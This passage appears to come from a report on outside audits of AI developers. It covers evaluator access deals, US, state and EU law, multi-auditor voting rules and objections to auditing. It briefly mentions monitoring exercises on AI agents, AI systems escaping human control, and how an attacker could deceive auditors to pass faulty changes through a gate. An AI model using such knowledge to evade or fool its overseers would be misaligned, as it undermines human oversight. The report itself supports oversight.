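| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, August–October | About 11 weeks of internal data, and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Laptops, office space and internal tools for six people | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can comment on them |
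| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for a team of six over four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR acknowledges its own compromises. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and this affected which redactions it challenged. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although a customer might have found them useful.

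Terms have improved since then, but unevenly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under a veto because their review began before Anthropic announced its new policy. Anthropic set out that policy on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier still need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier don't. Only METR has reached the top tier.

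Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements with Apollo and three other groups but argues they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge of access equal to an employee's.

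The most informative result so far is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), in which METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's assessment. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had invited the review and was about to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to want a milder verdict.

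None of these reviews set out to measure how many faulty code changes a developer's gate approves. METR came closest, with two exercises that tested how well companies monitor their agents. METR's *Updates* lists both the March 2026 exercise at Anthropic and the one at OpenAI.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No US federal law requires an AI developer to let in an outside auditor. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that lets the government access top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, partly because the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. The framework concerns model releases,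 so it doesn't provide for audits of the code a developer uses internally.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Under such a pledge, each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates terms with them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires an audit. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which differs from those two laws mainly in requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from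 DC*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports a Massachusetts proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but doesn't require an outside evaluator. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Verma and colleagues describe a separate system for "high-risk" products, such as some biometric ones, in which government-approved organisations called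 notified bodies sometimes have to check a product before sale. A coding model doesn't fall under that system merely because it writes code.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, one of several competing proposals in Congress. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises it. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the government would license private verifiers to monitor developers continuously and report to a federal agency at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years, Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports.

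In its own framework, published that month, Anthropic called for mandatory independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and for government power to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published in October and which was weaker in some respects. Under that bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws.

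Licensing evaluators could both strengthen and weaken their independence. Without it, a developer can choose a lenient evaluator, as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment there. But strict licensing could leave too few evaluators to serve every developer, and a government can withdraw licences from evaluators it dislikes.

Even a mandatory audit needs a standard to measure against. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy, with few rules about its content. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company followed its policy even if the policy was weak.

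### Turning several verdicts into one decision

A *multi-party audit* needs a rule for combining the auditors' verdicts. Suppose three independent auditors examine every change, and each auditor misses 20% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of good code.

Suppose three auditors each miss 20% of faults and wrongly flag 10% of good changes, and their errors are independent. If any one auditor can block a change, a fault passes only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But this rule also blocks 27.1% of good changes, because all three auditors approve a good change only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. If two must agree to block a change, a fault passes when at least two auditors miss it. The chance is 0.8% that all three miss it plus 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6% that exactly two do, or 10.4% in total. This rule blocks 2.8% of good changes.

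| Rule | Faults that pass | Good code stopped | Result for 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 20% | 10% | 10 faults pass, 95 good changes stopped |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 27.1% | Fewer than 1 fault passes, 257 good changes stopped |
| Two of three must agree to block | 10.4% | 2.8% | 5 faults pass, 27 good changes stopped |
| All three must agree to block | 48.8% | 0.1% | 24 faults pass, 1 good change stopped |

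The two-of-three rule is better than a single auditor on both counts. Whether it is worth three times the cost depends on how much damage the five extra faults would do. A company could use the rule for ordinary changes but let any one auditor block a change to the gate itself, because a fault there could affect every later decision.

The rule also determines how many auditors an attacker has to deceive or corrupt. If any one auditor can block a change, the attacker needs all three, but one stubborn or hostile auditor can stop every change. If two must agree to block, deceiving two is enough to get a bad change through. Brundage and colleagues' third assurance level assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. That auditor can stop a bad change only by blocking it alone or persuading someone else to block it.

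These figures depend on the auditors failing independently. Suppose 10% of all faults fall in a blind spot that all three share, and each auditor independently misses one in nine of the remaining faults. Each still misses 20% overall, so testing them separately would give the same scores as before. But if any one auditor can block code, 10.1% of faults now pass instead of 0.8%, and adding more auditors with the same blind spot could not bring this below 10%. Under the two-of-three rule, the share rises only from 10.4% to 13.1%. The shared blind spot therefore does more damage to the rule that lets any one auditor block, and that rule still stops 27.1% of good code if false alarms remain independent.

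A developer can look for such a blind spot by sending the same planted faults to all three auditors and counting how many all three miss. Out of 500 faults, all three should miss about four if the auditors are independent, compared with about 50 in the second case. The test won't reveal the blind spot if none of the planted faults falls inside it.

Auditors from separate organisations can share dependencies other than a model. If all three auditors rely on a log that the company supplies, none of them will notice when someone deletes an entry from it. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for several teams with "no shared dependencies" at their highest level, which is harder to arrange than separate ownership.

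### Objections to outside audits

Developers worry that auditors could take their methods to a rival, or that an attacker could steal them from the auditors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive work, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they use codenames. METR has still had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI reduced the risk in its summer review by supplying devices that never left the building. An audit of a gate can use the same kind of devices, and it requires no information about how the company designs its models.

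Secrecy also limits what the public gains. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of how fast the company's research was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details would help others go faster. That is a reasonable defence for withholding details of research methods, but it would be much weaker for a gate's recall or its number of overrides, which reveal little to a competitor.

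The costs in AVERI's proposal are modest for a leading developer but could be prohibitive for a small one. They also put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors skip the audit, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want wide participation. Delay is less of a problem for an audit of a gate, because the auditor samples changes after the gate has decided on them.

There may be too few qualified auditors. The security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting auditors and letting specialist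 firms work under a lead auditor. This would take time, and until then the same few groups will examine most developers. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it learn by comparing them, but anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

Auditors on friendly terms with a company may become too close to it. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR refuses company money, which protects it from the pressure that accounting firms face, and its November review shows that it will contradict Anthropic in public. But relying on donations doesn't protect a reviewer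 from losing the access it needs for its next review. A legal right of access would, if the law also prevented the developer from choosing a more agreeable reviewer.

An audit can also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature. She notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. She wants the evidence to be public, because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' private judgment.

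Her objection is weaker when applied to a deployment gate than to an AI model's intentions. There is a definite answer to whether a running program has a valid approval and whether the gate caught a planted fault. An outside auditor can publish how many changes it sampled, how many faults it planted, how many the gate missed and which areas it couldn't examine, without revealing any of the company's code.
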